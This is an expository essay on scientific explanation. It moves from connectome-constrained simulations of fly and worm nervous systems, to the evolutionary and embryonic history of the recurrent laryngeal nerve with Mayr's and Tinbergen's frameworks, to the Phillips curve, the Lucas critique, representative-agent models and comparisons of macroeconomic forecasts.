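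Some of the simulation's correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attract the fly to food. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, and activating them in real flies made the animals less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to aBN1, a cell that can trigger grooming. JO-CE has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F has 78, so judging by synapse counts alone, both should activate it. The simulation predicted that only JO-CE would do so strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, JO-F also activates three cells that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those cells allows JO-F to activate it. The team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

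The simulation wrongly predicted that an inhibitory cell type called Phantom would have no effect on the proboscis. Cells in the simulation are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory cell on its own has no activity to suppress. The simulation also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, signals similar to those missing from the worm's wiring diagram.

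The fly and worm results are compatible because they answer different questions. Randi and colleagues wanted to predict the size of the response for every pair of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a cell would respond or a movement would occur, in circuits whose sensory inputs and motor outputs were already known from earlier experiments. Differences in signal strength that ruin the first kind of prediction may not affect the second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that another group has since used the simulation beyond feeding and grooming, to identify separate circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

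### Adding a task to the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring with an assumption about what the circuit is for. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram does not include how quickly a neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse, but they reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers by assuming that neurons of the same type are alike.

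They found those numbers by training the network with gradient descent to estimate how things move in film clips, without using any recordings from flies. They did this 50 times and compared the ten best versions with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30.

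The trained networks also reproduced how a cell type called T4 detects the direction of a bright edge. The subtype T4c, which responds most strongly to upward motion, receives fast excitation from the point at the centre of its view and slower inhibition from a point just above. An edge moving up reaches the excitatory point first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the inhibitory point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives together with the excitation and largely cancels it. Experimenters had found a similar mechanism in real flies.

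Both the wiring and the task were necessary. With the full wiring but random values for the unknowns, the model still predicted well which cells prefer brighter or darker light, but it predicted direction poorly. Its predictions were poor when it had the task but only a list of which cell types connect.

Even together, they did not determine which direction of motion T4c cells prefer. Among the 50 versions, some had T4c cells that prefer upward motion, some downward motion and some neither. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct, upward-preferring versions performed best, but by less than half a per cent over the reversed ones. In the reversed versions, two inputs to T4c had also swapped their preferences for bright and dark. A recording from T4c alone is enough to reject the wrong versions and correctly predict the preferences of both inputs.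 *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work that supports the same conclusion, that one wiring diagram can allow many kinds of activity and that recordings from a few neurons can distinguish between them.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method works because each neuron connects to relatively few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. To test this, they trained small artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated them as brains with known wiring. They then gave a second network the same connections, trained it on the same task and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. When the second network also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every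 case.

In Marr's terms, they supplied most of the implementation and a guess about the computation, then used training to find a procedure that fits both. The training does not explain the history of the fly's visual system, which evolved rather than being trained on film clips. A similar method has worked for the mouse. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes a network with connections based on the mouse retina. The network learned to detect motion, and some of its units came to resemble retinal cell types.

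### What a parts list needs beside it

Jonas and Kording could simulate their chip perfectly, but they could not explain how it works from their data. Their methods identified neither the chip's task nor the intermediate parts, such as adders, that connect the task to the transistors. Researchers who study worms and flies also lack some of the information a simulation needs. The review *Connectomes* describes a simulation based on a connectome as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, not of the living brain. Explaining a system therefore requires two things besides a list of its parts and connections. One is how the parts behave, including the strength, sign and timing of their connections and any signals that bypass the wiring. The other is a well-supported idea of what the system does and which groups of parts do it.

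Different assumptions about how neurons behave can lead to opposite conclusions from the same kind of map. Researchers who trace routes through the fly's wiring find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* adds a simple model of neural activity and instead finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect each other. It concludes that people will have to stimulate neurons and measure the effects to find out how far signals travel.

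The choice of task also needs independent evidence. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), a network with the connections of the whole fly brain learns to add numbers, such as 38 + 45, when training adjusts the strength of each connection separately. No fly adds two-digit numbers, so showing that a wiring diagram can support a task is not evidence that the animal performs it. Lappalainen and colleagues had better reason to choose motion, because experimenters had already found cells in this circuit that respond to it. Their model also had far fewer parameters to adjust.

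A wiring diagram can still suggest where to look for the cells that perform a task. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) infers from connections alone that six cell types in the fly's visual system respond to the orientation of what the fly sees and help it recognise shapes. He presents this as a prediction for experimenters to test.

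## The laryngeal nerve: a structure explained by its history

A wiring diagram shows where a nerve goes but not why it goes that way. The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box, at the top of the windpipe, takes an odd route. Its fibres leave the skull inside a larger nerve called the vagus, run down the neck past the larynx and enter the chest. There they branch off, loop under a large artery near the heart and run back up the neck to the larynx. Each side of the body has one of these nerves.

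McGill University puts the detour in humans at about 10 centimetres. It is far longer in giraffes. The tallest have necks up to 2.4 metres long, so the fibres travel nearly 5 metres in all, according to Wedel (2012) in *A monument of inefficiency*. Another nerve, the superior laryngeal nerve, takes a more direct path from a giraffe's brain to its larynx and is less than a metre long.

### What the parts leave unexplained

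Anatomists know the nerve's parts and functions well. Some of its fibres control most of the muscles of the larynx. These muscles close the airway when an animal swallows, hold pressure in the chest and, in many species, produce the voice. Other fibres carry sensation from the windpipe and the oesophagus.

Someone with a complete record of these fibres could work out how long signals take to travel along them. If signals move at 50 metres per second, a 5-metre path takes 100 milliseconds, while a 1-metre path would take 20. The record would also show that giraffes partly make up for the delay with thicker fibres and more myelin, the insulating sheath that speeds up signals. Someone could even use it to predict that cutting the nerve paralyses the vocal fold on that side.

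But none of this explains the detour, because a nerve that ran straight to the larynx could carry the same signals in less time and with less tissue. The nerve's function determines where it starts and ends, but many routes could connect those two points. The function also doesn't explain why the left nerve loops under the aorta, the main artery from the heart, while the right one loops under the subclavian artery, which supplies the right arm.

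### From gills to a neck

The historical explanation begins with fish and continues in the embryo.

1. In a fish, the heart pumps blood through a series of arteries, one for each gill arch (the bars that support the gills). The vagus sends branches to the rear arches. The heart lies close to the gills, so a branch can pass behind an artery and still take a short, nearly straight path.
2. The embryos of tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants, form a similar series of arches and arteries. Anatomists number the arteries from the head end. The nerve to the future larynx passes behind the sixth and last of them.
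3. The neck then grows longer, and the heart moves down into the chest with its arteries. The nerve already connects the brain to the larynx, and it can't pass through the artery in front of it. The artery therefore pulls the nerve down, and the fibres lengthen to stay connected at both ends.
4. The arteries develop differently on the two sides. On the left, part of the sixth becomes a vessel that lets blood bypass the lungs before birth, and the nerve stays hooked under it, beside the aorta. On the right, the corresponding part disappears. The nerve slips up to the fourth artery, which becomes the first part of the right subclavian.

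The nerve's embryonic history explains how the loop forms in each animal, but not why the nerve starts out behind an artery. Its evolutionary history explains that starting position. Tetrapods inherited it from fish, in which it caused no detour.

The evidence for the evolutionary part of the explanation comes from comparing species. Wedel notes that the nerve takes the same path around these arteries in all living tetrapods, and Wedel (2016) shows the loop in a frog, which has hardly any neck. The common ancestor of tetrapods therefore probably had the same path, and so did the dinosaurs. In *Supersaurus*, whose neck was at least 14 metres long, the fibres would have been more than 28 metres long. This figure depends on the pattern in living animals, because nobody can examine the nerve in a *Supersaurus*.

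### A missing artery

Doctors can test the embryonic part of the explanation in living people. If an artery holds the right nerve down, the nerve should run directly to the larynx in anyone whose right fourth arch artery disappeared early in development. In these people, the artery to the right arm, called an aberrant subclavian artery, grows from the far end of the aortic arch instead and usually crosses behind the oesophagus. The left nerve should still loop around the aorta, because nothing has changed on that side.

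In a few people, doctors find that the right laryngeal nerve runs directly to the larynx. Henry, Sanna and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, combined 53 studies of 33,571 right nerves and estimated that 0.7 per cent take this route. In studies of cadavers the figure was 1.4 per cent, which may be closer to the truth because surgeons see less of the neck during an operation. Properzi, Yagnik and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical anatomy of the recurrent laryngeal nerve*, found 39 direct nerves on 4,974 right sides, or 0.78 per cent, and none on the left.

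Most people with a direct right nerve also have the aberrant artery. Henry and colleagues give the share as 86.7 per cent in their abstract and 89.3 per cent in their results. *Aberrant Right Subclavian Artery With a Bicarotid Trunk* reports that only 0.5 to 2 per cent of the general population have this artery. The two anomalies also occur at roughly the same rate, as expected if one causes the other.

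The left side provides another test. Henry and colleagues found only two nerves that ran directly among 20,006 on the left. Both were in people with situs inversus, whose internal organs mirror the usual arrangement. In these people the aorta arches to the right, so the left side develops as the right side normally does. *Left Nonrecurrent Laryngeal Nerve* counts six direct left nerves in the medical literature.

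The remaining 11 to 13 per cent of direct right nerves are a problem for the theory, because the people who have them seem to have normal arteries. Some of the reports may be mistakes. Henry and colleagues mention that nobody confirmed these nerves branched from the vagus, and that a surgeon could have mistaken a link between two other nerves for a direct laryngeal nerve. If some of the reports are correct, a missing artery is not the only cause of a direct route.

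Anatomists knew about the direct nerve by 1823, before they understood the embryology, so the theory did not predict its existence in advance. But it does make a new prediction for every patient. *Nonrecurrent inferior laryngeal nerves and anatomical findings during thyroid surgery* (Kato, Toriumi and colleagues, 2016) describes a 30-year-old woman with thyroid cancer whose scan showed the aberrant artery. Her surgeons therefore expected a direct nerve, and found two on that side. They could predict from the artery that the nerve would not loop, but not how many branches it would have or exactly where they would run.

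Surgeons need to know this because they operate on the thyroid gland, right next to the nerve. They usually look for the nerve coming up from the chest, but a direct nerve crosses the neck from the side, where they may cut it before recognising it. Cutting it can paralyse a vocal fold. Henry and colleagues cite a nearly sixfold increase in nerve injuries when surgeons had not detected a direct nerve, and recommend an ultrasound scan before any operation on the front of the neck. In one study, such scans were over 98 per cent accurate. Three patients in the group without scans had nerve palsy, compared with none in the scanned group, but these numbers are too small to show how much the scans helped.

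The direct nerve may also explain why giraffes haven't evolved a shorter route. Natural selection can only favour variants that occur. Wedel points out that the known variants straighten the nerve on one side only, because the nerve on the other side still has to pass around the aorta. They also come with abnormal arteries. A giraffe with direct nerves on both sides would need a different arrangement early in the embryo, and no known tetrapod has one. The detour may also harm a giraffe too little for selection to matter much, and the human variants don't rule that out.

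### Mayr's two kinds of cause

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that biologists often argued about causes because they were answering different questions. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, divided the subject into functional biology, which asks how something works, and evolutionary biology, which asks how it came to be that way. His example was a warbler that left his summer home in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes of its departure:

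- It eats insects and would starve there in winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals by migrating. A screech owl nesting nearby lacks this and stays all year.
- The days had become short enough to make it ready to migrate.
- A cold air mass arrived that day.

Mayr called the last two proximate causes, which act on the individual bird during its life. He called the first two ultimate causes, because they explain how natural selection gave the species its inherited responses. He thought a complete explanation needed both kinds. For example, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to even a very young tadpole makes its legs grow. Mayr saw no conflict, because the gland explains when the legs grow and natural selection explains why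 frogs have a programme for growing them.

Mayr counts embryonic development as a proximate cause because it carries out instructions already in the fertilised egg. The historical explanation of the laryngeal nerve therefore includes both proximate and ultimate causes. Separating the two also helps make sense of his claim that the theory of natural selection can explain a great deal but predict very little. Nobody could have predicted the giraffe's nerve by looking at an early fish, and the successful predictions about surgical patients come from the embryonic part of the explanation.

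Philosophers still disagree about how to draw Mayr's distinction. *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) finds false statements in his essay but keeps a version of the distinction, as one between dynamical and statistical explanations. A dynamical explanation follows a chain of events, such as the development of one embryo, while a statistical explanation, such as one based on natural selection, concerns how often different variants survive and reproduce in a population.

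### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen proposed a finer division. He took three problems listed by the biologist Julian Huxley and added a fourth, individual development. His four questions apply to structures as well as behaviour.

| Tinbergen's question | The warbler's migration | The laryngeal nerve's route |
|---|---|---|
| Causation: what makes it work now? | Short days make the bird ready, and cold weather sets it off | Signals travel down the vagus, around the artery and up to the larynx |
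| Survival value: how does it help the animal? | The bird avoids a winter without insects | The nerve protects the airway, but the detour has no known benefit |
| Development: how does it arise in the individual? | Probably without teaching, since hand-raised garden warblers become restless in autumn with no adults to copy | The descending artery pulls the nerve into the chest |
| Evolution: how did it arise in the species? | Biologists disagree about whether its ancestors came from the tropics or the north | Tetrapods inherited the nerve's position from fish |

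Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, objects that the four questions are not really separate. Survival value helps drive evolution, and development has its own mechanisms and survival value. Tinbergen knew this, and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". The classification is still useful as a checklist, because a researcher who has answered the first two questions about the nerve can see from it that the nerve's development and evolution are still unexplained.

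### Untested stories about adaptation

Historical explanations are easy to invent. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused evolutionary biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits, making up a story about how natural selection had perfected each one, and trying another story if the first failed. "Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

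The spandrels are tapering triangular surfaces under the domes of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Gould and Lewontin argued that they are a by-product of putting domes on rounded arches, although mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect created them for the mosaics. Some biological traits may also be by-products. Why Evolution Is True's *its a spandrel sort of* (2009) gives the colour of blood as an example. Blood is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and the colour need not have helped any animal survive.

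One of their examples of an untested story is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the birds' nests. The resident males attacked it fiercely before their mates laid eggs and much less afterwards. Barash concluded that males had evolved to drive off rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin replied that the same males had seen the same stuffed bird each time and might have learned that it was harmless. Showing other males the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished between the two explanations.

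Mayr defended adaptive explanation in 1983, arguing that physiologists have learned a great deal by asking what a structure is for. William Harvey, for instance, discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves. Mayr also thought biologists should try adaptive explanations first, since it is nearly impossible to prove that a trait arose by chance. This is a good reason to look for a function, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has thought of the right test.

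A stronger reply is that people can test adaptive explanations, and did so long before 1979. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from their nests after the chicks hatch. To test whether this protects the brood, Tinbergen's team placed a broken shell at different distances from gull eggs. The shell evidently helps predators find the nest, since they took 42 per cent of the eggs when it was 15 centimetres away, 32 per cent at one metre and 21 per cent at two metres.

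Some explanations can be tested by checking the numbers they predict. A male dung fly fertilises more eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for another female. Geoffrey Parker measured both effects and calculated that a male should stop after about 41 minutes. Males stop after about 36. The small gap still needs explaining, but Parker's explanation made a prediction that could be wrong, unlike a story that could fit any result.

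In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that builders had other ways to support a dome on arches, and may well have chosen these surfaces because they were good for mosaics. His objection weakens the architectural metaphor, but it doesn't show that any particular biological trait is an adaptation.

Gould and Lewontin's warning therefore applies to untested stories, including stories about by-products and inherited constraints. The laryngeal nerve is a good example of an inherited constraint because that explanation has passed tests. People with a direct right nerve usually have no symptoms from it, which gives no support to the idea that they need the detour on both sides, for example so that the nerve can supply the windpipe and the oesophagus on its way up. Their left nerve still loops, so this doesn't rule out the detour having such a function.

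### Origin and present function

The gull experiment shows that removing eggshells protects a brood now, but not that the habit first spread for that reason. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that natural selection shaped for something else, or did not shape for any use at all. They kept "adaptation" for features that selection shaped for their present role.

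Charles Darwin had already described a good example. The bones of a newborn mammal's skull have gaps between them, which let the head change shape during birth. Young birds and reptiles have these gaps too, though they only have to get out of an egg. The gaps must therefore have existed before mammals began to give birth to live young, so they did not evolve to help with birth.

The laryngeal nerve's function has also changed. Its predecessor in fish served a gill arch, and in tetrapods the same region of the embryo forms part of the larynx. Someone who knew only the nerve's origin might guess that it still had something to do with gills. To find out what it does now, we have to look at the living animal, for example at what happens to the voice after a surgeon accidentally cuts the nerve.

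The distinction between adaptation and exaptation is not always sharp. Nearly every feature developed from something with an earlier use, so the label depends on how far back one looks. Selection also keeps modifying a feature after it takes on a new role. Gould and Vrba called such changes secondary adaptations, and the giraffe's thicker nerve fibres may be an example. Whichever label a feature gets, researchers have to test its current function separately.

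### When to start with history

History is the best starting point when the present layout is one of many that would work and the process that formed it is simpler or better recorded than the result. The laryngeal nerve meets both conditions. Many routes would connect the brain to the larynx, and the actual one results from a few movements that embryologists can observe in animal embryos.

The shape of a dolphin does not meet the first condition. Sharks, tuna and dolphins evolved from very different ancestors, but they all have smooth bodies that taper at both ends, because this shape reduces drag in water. The physics of swimming is therefore a better place to start than ancestry when explaining their general shape. History is useful for explaining the differences between them. For example, a dolphin's tail moves up and down, while a shark's moves from side to side, because dolphins descend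 from land mammals, whose backs bend up and down when they run.

Where the first condition holds but the second doesn't, history may be the right kind of explanation but a bad place to start. A warbler could spend the winter in many places, so its particular route probably depends on where its ancestors lived. But journeys don't fossilise, and researchers can make faster progress by keeping young birds in cages and changing the length of the day. Copies of a neural network's weights saved during training can provide a much better record for anyone looking for vestigial structures.

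## Inflation and unemployment: an aggregate relation that failed under policy

The Phillips curve, one of the best-known aggregate relations in economics, failed in the late 1960s and the 1970s because people can find out what their government is trying to do and change their plans. Molecules, by contrast, flow through a pipe in the same way whether or not an engineer has predicted the flow. The curve's failure persuaded many economists to rebuild their models from individual decisions.

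### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment in Britain with the growth of wages from 1861 to 1957. He fitted this formula to the years before the First World War:

w = −0.9 + 9.638 u^(−1.394)

Here u is the unemployment rate and w is the yearly growth of wages, both in per cent. The formula gives wage growth of 2.8 per cent a year when unemployment is 2 per cent, and none when it is 5.5 per cent. It also came close to actual wage growth in most years from 1948 to 1957, although Phillips had not used those years to fit it. The usual interpretation is that employers have to offer higher wages when few people are looking for work, and then raise prices to cover the cost.

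Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices in 1960. They estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6 per cent, while 3 per cent unemployment would mean inflation of 4 to 5 per cent a year. They warned that the curve could shift, but many people treated it as a menu of options for governments. For most of the 1960s, official American figures for inflation and unemployment followed such a curve.

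| Year | US unemployment (%) | US consumer price inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1963 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

US unemployment was almost the same in 1963, 1971 and 1979, but inflation rose from 1.3 to 4.4 to 11.3 per cent. Phillips's formula failed even more badly in Britain. It predicted wage growth of about 0.5 per cent at the 1975 unemployment rate of around 4 per cent, but wages grew by about 25 per cent.

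### Friedman and Phelps

Two economists predicted the failure while the curve still fitted the data. Edmund Phelps published his argument in 1967, and Milton Friedman presented his, *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968), to the American Economic Association in December 1967. Friedman reasoned that workers care about what their wages will buy, so the wage they accept depends on the prices they expect. Phillips had implicitly assumed that everyone always expects stable prices.

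If a central bank creates money faster to hold unemployment down, spending rises, and at first firms mostly respond by producing more. Prices then rise faster than wages, so labour becomes cheaper for employers and they hire more people. Workers accept the jobs because they still judge the wages by the old prices. Once they notice prices rising, they ask for higher wages, labour becomes more expensive again and unemployment goes back up. In Phelps's version, firms set their wages according to what they expect other firms to pay, with much the same result.

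Economists write this as the expectations-augmented Phillips curve:

π = πᵉ − a(u − u*)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and a measures how strongly unemployment affects inflation. u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches what people expect. Friedman called it the "natural rate". He thought it could change, since minimum wages, unions and information about vacancies all affect it, and he knew of no accurate way to measure it.

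Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, a = 1, and people expect last year's inflation to continue. Prices have been stable, and the government now holds unemployment at 3 per cent.

- Year 1: π = 0 − (3 − 5) = 2 per cent
- Year 2: π = 2 − (3 − 5) = 4 per cent

Keeping unemployment at the same rate requires inflation to rise by two more points every year. If the government instead keeps inflation at 2 per cent in the second year, unemployment returns to 5 per cent. If it wants stable prices again in the third year, when people expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment has to rise to 9 per cent. Friedman's example of such a reversal was Brazil, where unemployment rose sharply when inflation fell from over 75 per cent a year to about 45, because wages had kept rising at a pace that suited the old rate.

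Friedman guessed that the initial gain in jobs would last two to five years, and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. Keynesian economists later blamed much of 1970s inflation on other causes, especially oil, whose price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. That explanation is plausible for 1974 and 1975, but the American curve had already shifted by 1971.

Most economists accepted the idea in stages. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, recall that early estimates showed the curve shifting by less than the full change in expected inflation, which would leave governments a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The experience of the 1970s and a new theory of expectations later persuaded economists that the curve shifts by the full change.

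### Lucas's critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the problem went far beyond the Phillips curve. He described his essay as the elaboration of a single syllogism, which, with its unstated steps included, runs roughly as follows.

1. The equations of an economic model describe how people and firms make decisions, such as how much of their income to spend.
2. People make the best decisions they can given what they expect, so their decisions depend on expected prices, taxes and incomes.
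3. Their expectations depend on how prices, taxes and incomes really behave, and policy is part of what drives these.
4. A change in the policy rule therefore changes people's decisions, and with them the numbers in the equations.
5. A model fitted under the old rule is therefore no guide to the effects of a new one, however well it fits.

The early tests of Friedman's idea show how this can mislead. Suppose that under the old policy each year's inflation rate is on average half the previous year's, so sensible people expect half of last year's rate. An economist who fits a curve to these data finds that inflation equals half of last year's rate, minus (u − 5), where u is the unemployment rate in per cent. The economist calculates that the country could have 3 per cent unemployment permanently, with steady inflation of 4 per cent. But if the government tries this, people learn to expect 4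 per cent inflation and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. Lucas makes the same point algebraically, with output in place of unemployment.

Policy can also change how strongly output responds to inflation. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of their product rise can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, and only the first is a reason to produce more. If the two sources of variation are equally large, the seller attributes half of any surprise to demand for the product. If erratic policy makes the variance of general prices nine times as large, the seller attributes only a tenth to demand, and the same surprise raises output only a fifth as much.

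The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had assumed that firms expect any tax credit to be permanent when they estimated how credits affect investment. Lucas recalculated the effect for a temporary credit. He assumed that capital costs 14 per cent a year and that machines lose 15 per cent of their value each year. Leaving out the tax on profits, keeping a $100 machine for a year then costs $29. A permanent 10 per cent credit reduces this by $2.90, to $26.10.

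Now suppose that each credit lasts one year, and that in any year without one there is a one-in-five chance of a credit the next year. With the credit, a firm can buy the machine for $90 and it will be worth $85 a year later, so using it for the year costs $17.60. Without the credit, the year costs $30.70, because a future credit might lower the machine's resale value. The credit now saves $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as in the permanent case. Governments usually offer such credits to get firms to invest during a slump, so the temporary case is the relevant one.

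Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts and noted that forecasters improved them by continually adjusting the equations to correct for recent errors. Such adjustments work while policy stays much the same, but forecasters can't use them to predict what a new policy would do.

Given unemployment and past inflation, individual plans seemed conditionally irrelevant to current inflation. This held only while the policy rule stayed the same, because people with the same recent experience form similar expectations under a steady rule. If someone could have changed what Americans expected in 1963 without changing unemployment, inflation would have changed too. The data from those years contained no such case, so the curve could fit them well even though expectations mattered. Adding expected inflation to the curve fixes much of the problem, and the result is still an aggregate model. But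 to predict how expectations will respond to a new policy, we have to know something about the people who hold them.

### Models built from individual choices

Lucas proposed working out how people's decisions depend on the policy rule. This led to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which central banks now use widely. The modeller specifies what households want and what firms can produce, assumes that policy changes neither, and calculates the best decisions under each rule. Most of these models use John Muth's idea of rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts match the true probabilities given the information they have. If the government in the earlier example credibly announces 4 per cent inflation, people with rational expectations expect 4 per cent at once, and unemployment never falls.

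This approach can only compare rules that people understand. Lucas thought nobody could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* argues that Friedman's main aim was also to make a case for rules over discretion. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, describes work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that Lucas's remedy is open to his own critique. Rational people should anticipate that the government may change its rule, but the calculation treats a change as a complete surprise.

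### From individual demand to market demand

Most early DSGE models treated all households as one "representative agent". The economist Alan Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this assumes how households' many different decisions add up, when the model should explain it.

His main evidence is a set of theorems that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. They concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. For a textbook consumer, excess demand has three properties. It changes continuously with prices, its total value is zero because people can only spend what they have, and it depends only on relative prices. Market excess demand has these properties too, but it need not have any others. Debreu showed that for any function with the three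 properties, some group of textbook consumers has exactly that excess demand, as long as no price is close to zero.

Suppose there are two goods, and at relative price p the market's excess demand for the first is −(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3). Supply equals demand at prices of 1, 2 and 3. At 2.5 the excess demand is +0.375, so buyers push the price up towards 3. At 1.5 it is −0.375, so the price falls towards 1. The market therefore has two stable prices and an unstable one between them, although every consumer is rational. A single textbook consumer would have one stable equilibrium. Economists can get a definite answer by treating the whole market as one consumer, but individual rationality doesn't justify this.

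Kirman also objected that a representative agent who fits the data before a policy change may not fit afterwards. For example, say one household spends 90 per cent of any extra income and another spends 30 per cent. A tax that moves $100 from the second to the first leaves average income unchanged, so a representative household would spend the same as before, but the two real households together spend $60 more. The distribution of income has no effect on total spending only if every household spends the same share of an extra dollar. Kirman cites an example from Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers one of two situations while everyone it represents prefers the other.

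Later work has mostly supported him. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that a group's preferences match those of a representative member only under very strong restrictions. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and found that a single household could account for its totals only if it had strange or unstable preferences. This is a serious problem for the remedy for Lucas's critique, which relies on stable preferences.

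### The defenders' replies

Yves Balasko pointed out that excluding prices near zero matters, because economists know something about demand when a good is almost free. That knowledge rules out many of the odd functions. Kirman replied that this did not materially affect his argument. Debreu had also shown that equilibria are normally separate, so one could hope that after a small change the economy moves to the nearest one. Another reply is that the theorems show only that *some* population would produce a given market demand. Actual tastes and incomes are not arbitrary, and Kirman himself thought that differences between people might make total demand better behaved.

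The most substantial reply has been to replace the single household with many. Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models include households with different incomes and savings, so they can represent the $100 transfer above. Many of these models build on a 1998 result by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who found that people in their model could forecast prices well from average wealth alone. Krusell and Smith thus checked for approximate conditional irrelevance instead of assuming it.

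It does not hold in every such model. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) objects that, in theory, someone considering a mortgage would have to forecast interest rates by forecasting how every kind of asset holding in the economy will change. HANK models are also hard to test. In *Beyond Aggregate VARs*, Huber, Koop and Matthes (2026) write that these models still lack an established empirical benchmark, and propose one that includes distributions from household surveys.

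### Comparing the forecasts

Agent-based models are another way to start from individuals. They simulate many households, firms and banks that follow rules of thumb, without assuming that anyone behaves optimally or that markets are in equilibrium. Critics have long objected that a modeller with so many free choices can match any pattern. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tried to answer this objection by taking most of their model's numbers from Austrian statistics and testing it on data they had not used to fit it.

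Poledna and colleagues started the simulation from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, averaged 500 runs each time, and compared the forecasts with those of a DSGE model and several statistical models. An AR(1) model predicts a variable from its own previous value, and a VAR(1) uses the previous values of several variables. A VECM also includes long-run relations between them. The table gives root mean squared errors, which give large misses more weight. Some values are calculated from the percentage differences reported in the paper.

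| Model | GDP, 1 quarter ahead (%) | GDP, 1 year ahead (%) | GDP, 3 years ahead (%) | Quarterly inflation, 1 year ahead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 | 0.28 |
| VAR(1) | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 | 0.28 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 | 0.28 |

Poledna and colleagues fairly conclude that their model can compete with the standard ones. But neither their model nor the DSGE model beat the AR(1) model on GDP by a statistically significant margin at any horizon. The VECM, which contains no households or firms, had the smallest GDP errors but was the worst at inflation. The test also used revised statistics that forecasters would not have had at the time, and it covered a decade without a crash like that of 2008.

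Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, added housing and a more detailed credit market to the earlier agent-based model and tuned the free parameters to past data. They report that in 33 of 38 countries, their model had smaller errors than both the earlier model and an AR(1) model for every variable they considered. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one small economy, but the comparison did not include a DSGE model.

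Using far more computing improves a purely statistical model's forecasts surprisingly little. *MACROCAST* (2026) describes a neural network for forecasting economic time series and tests it on 123 monthly American ones. The network's median error was 97.1 per cent of the AR(1) model's one month ahead and 99.5 per cent a year ahead.

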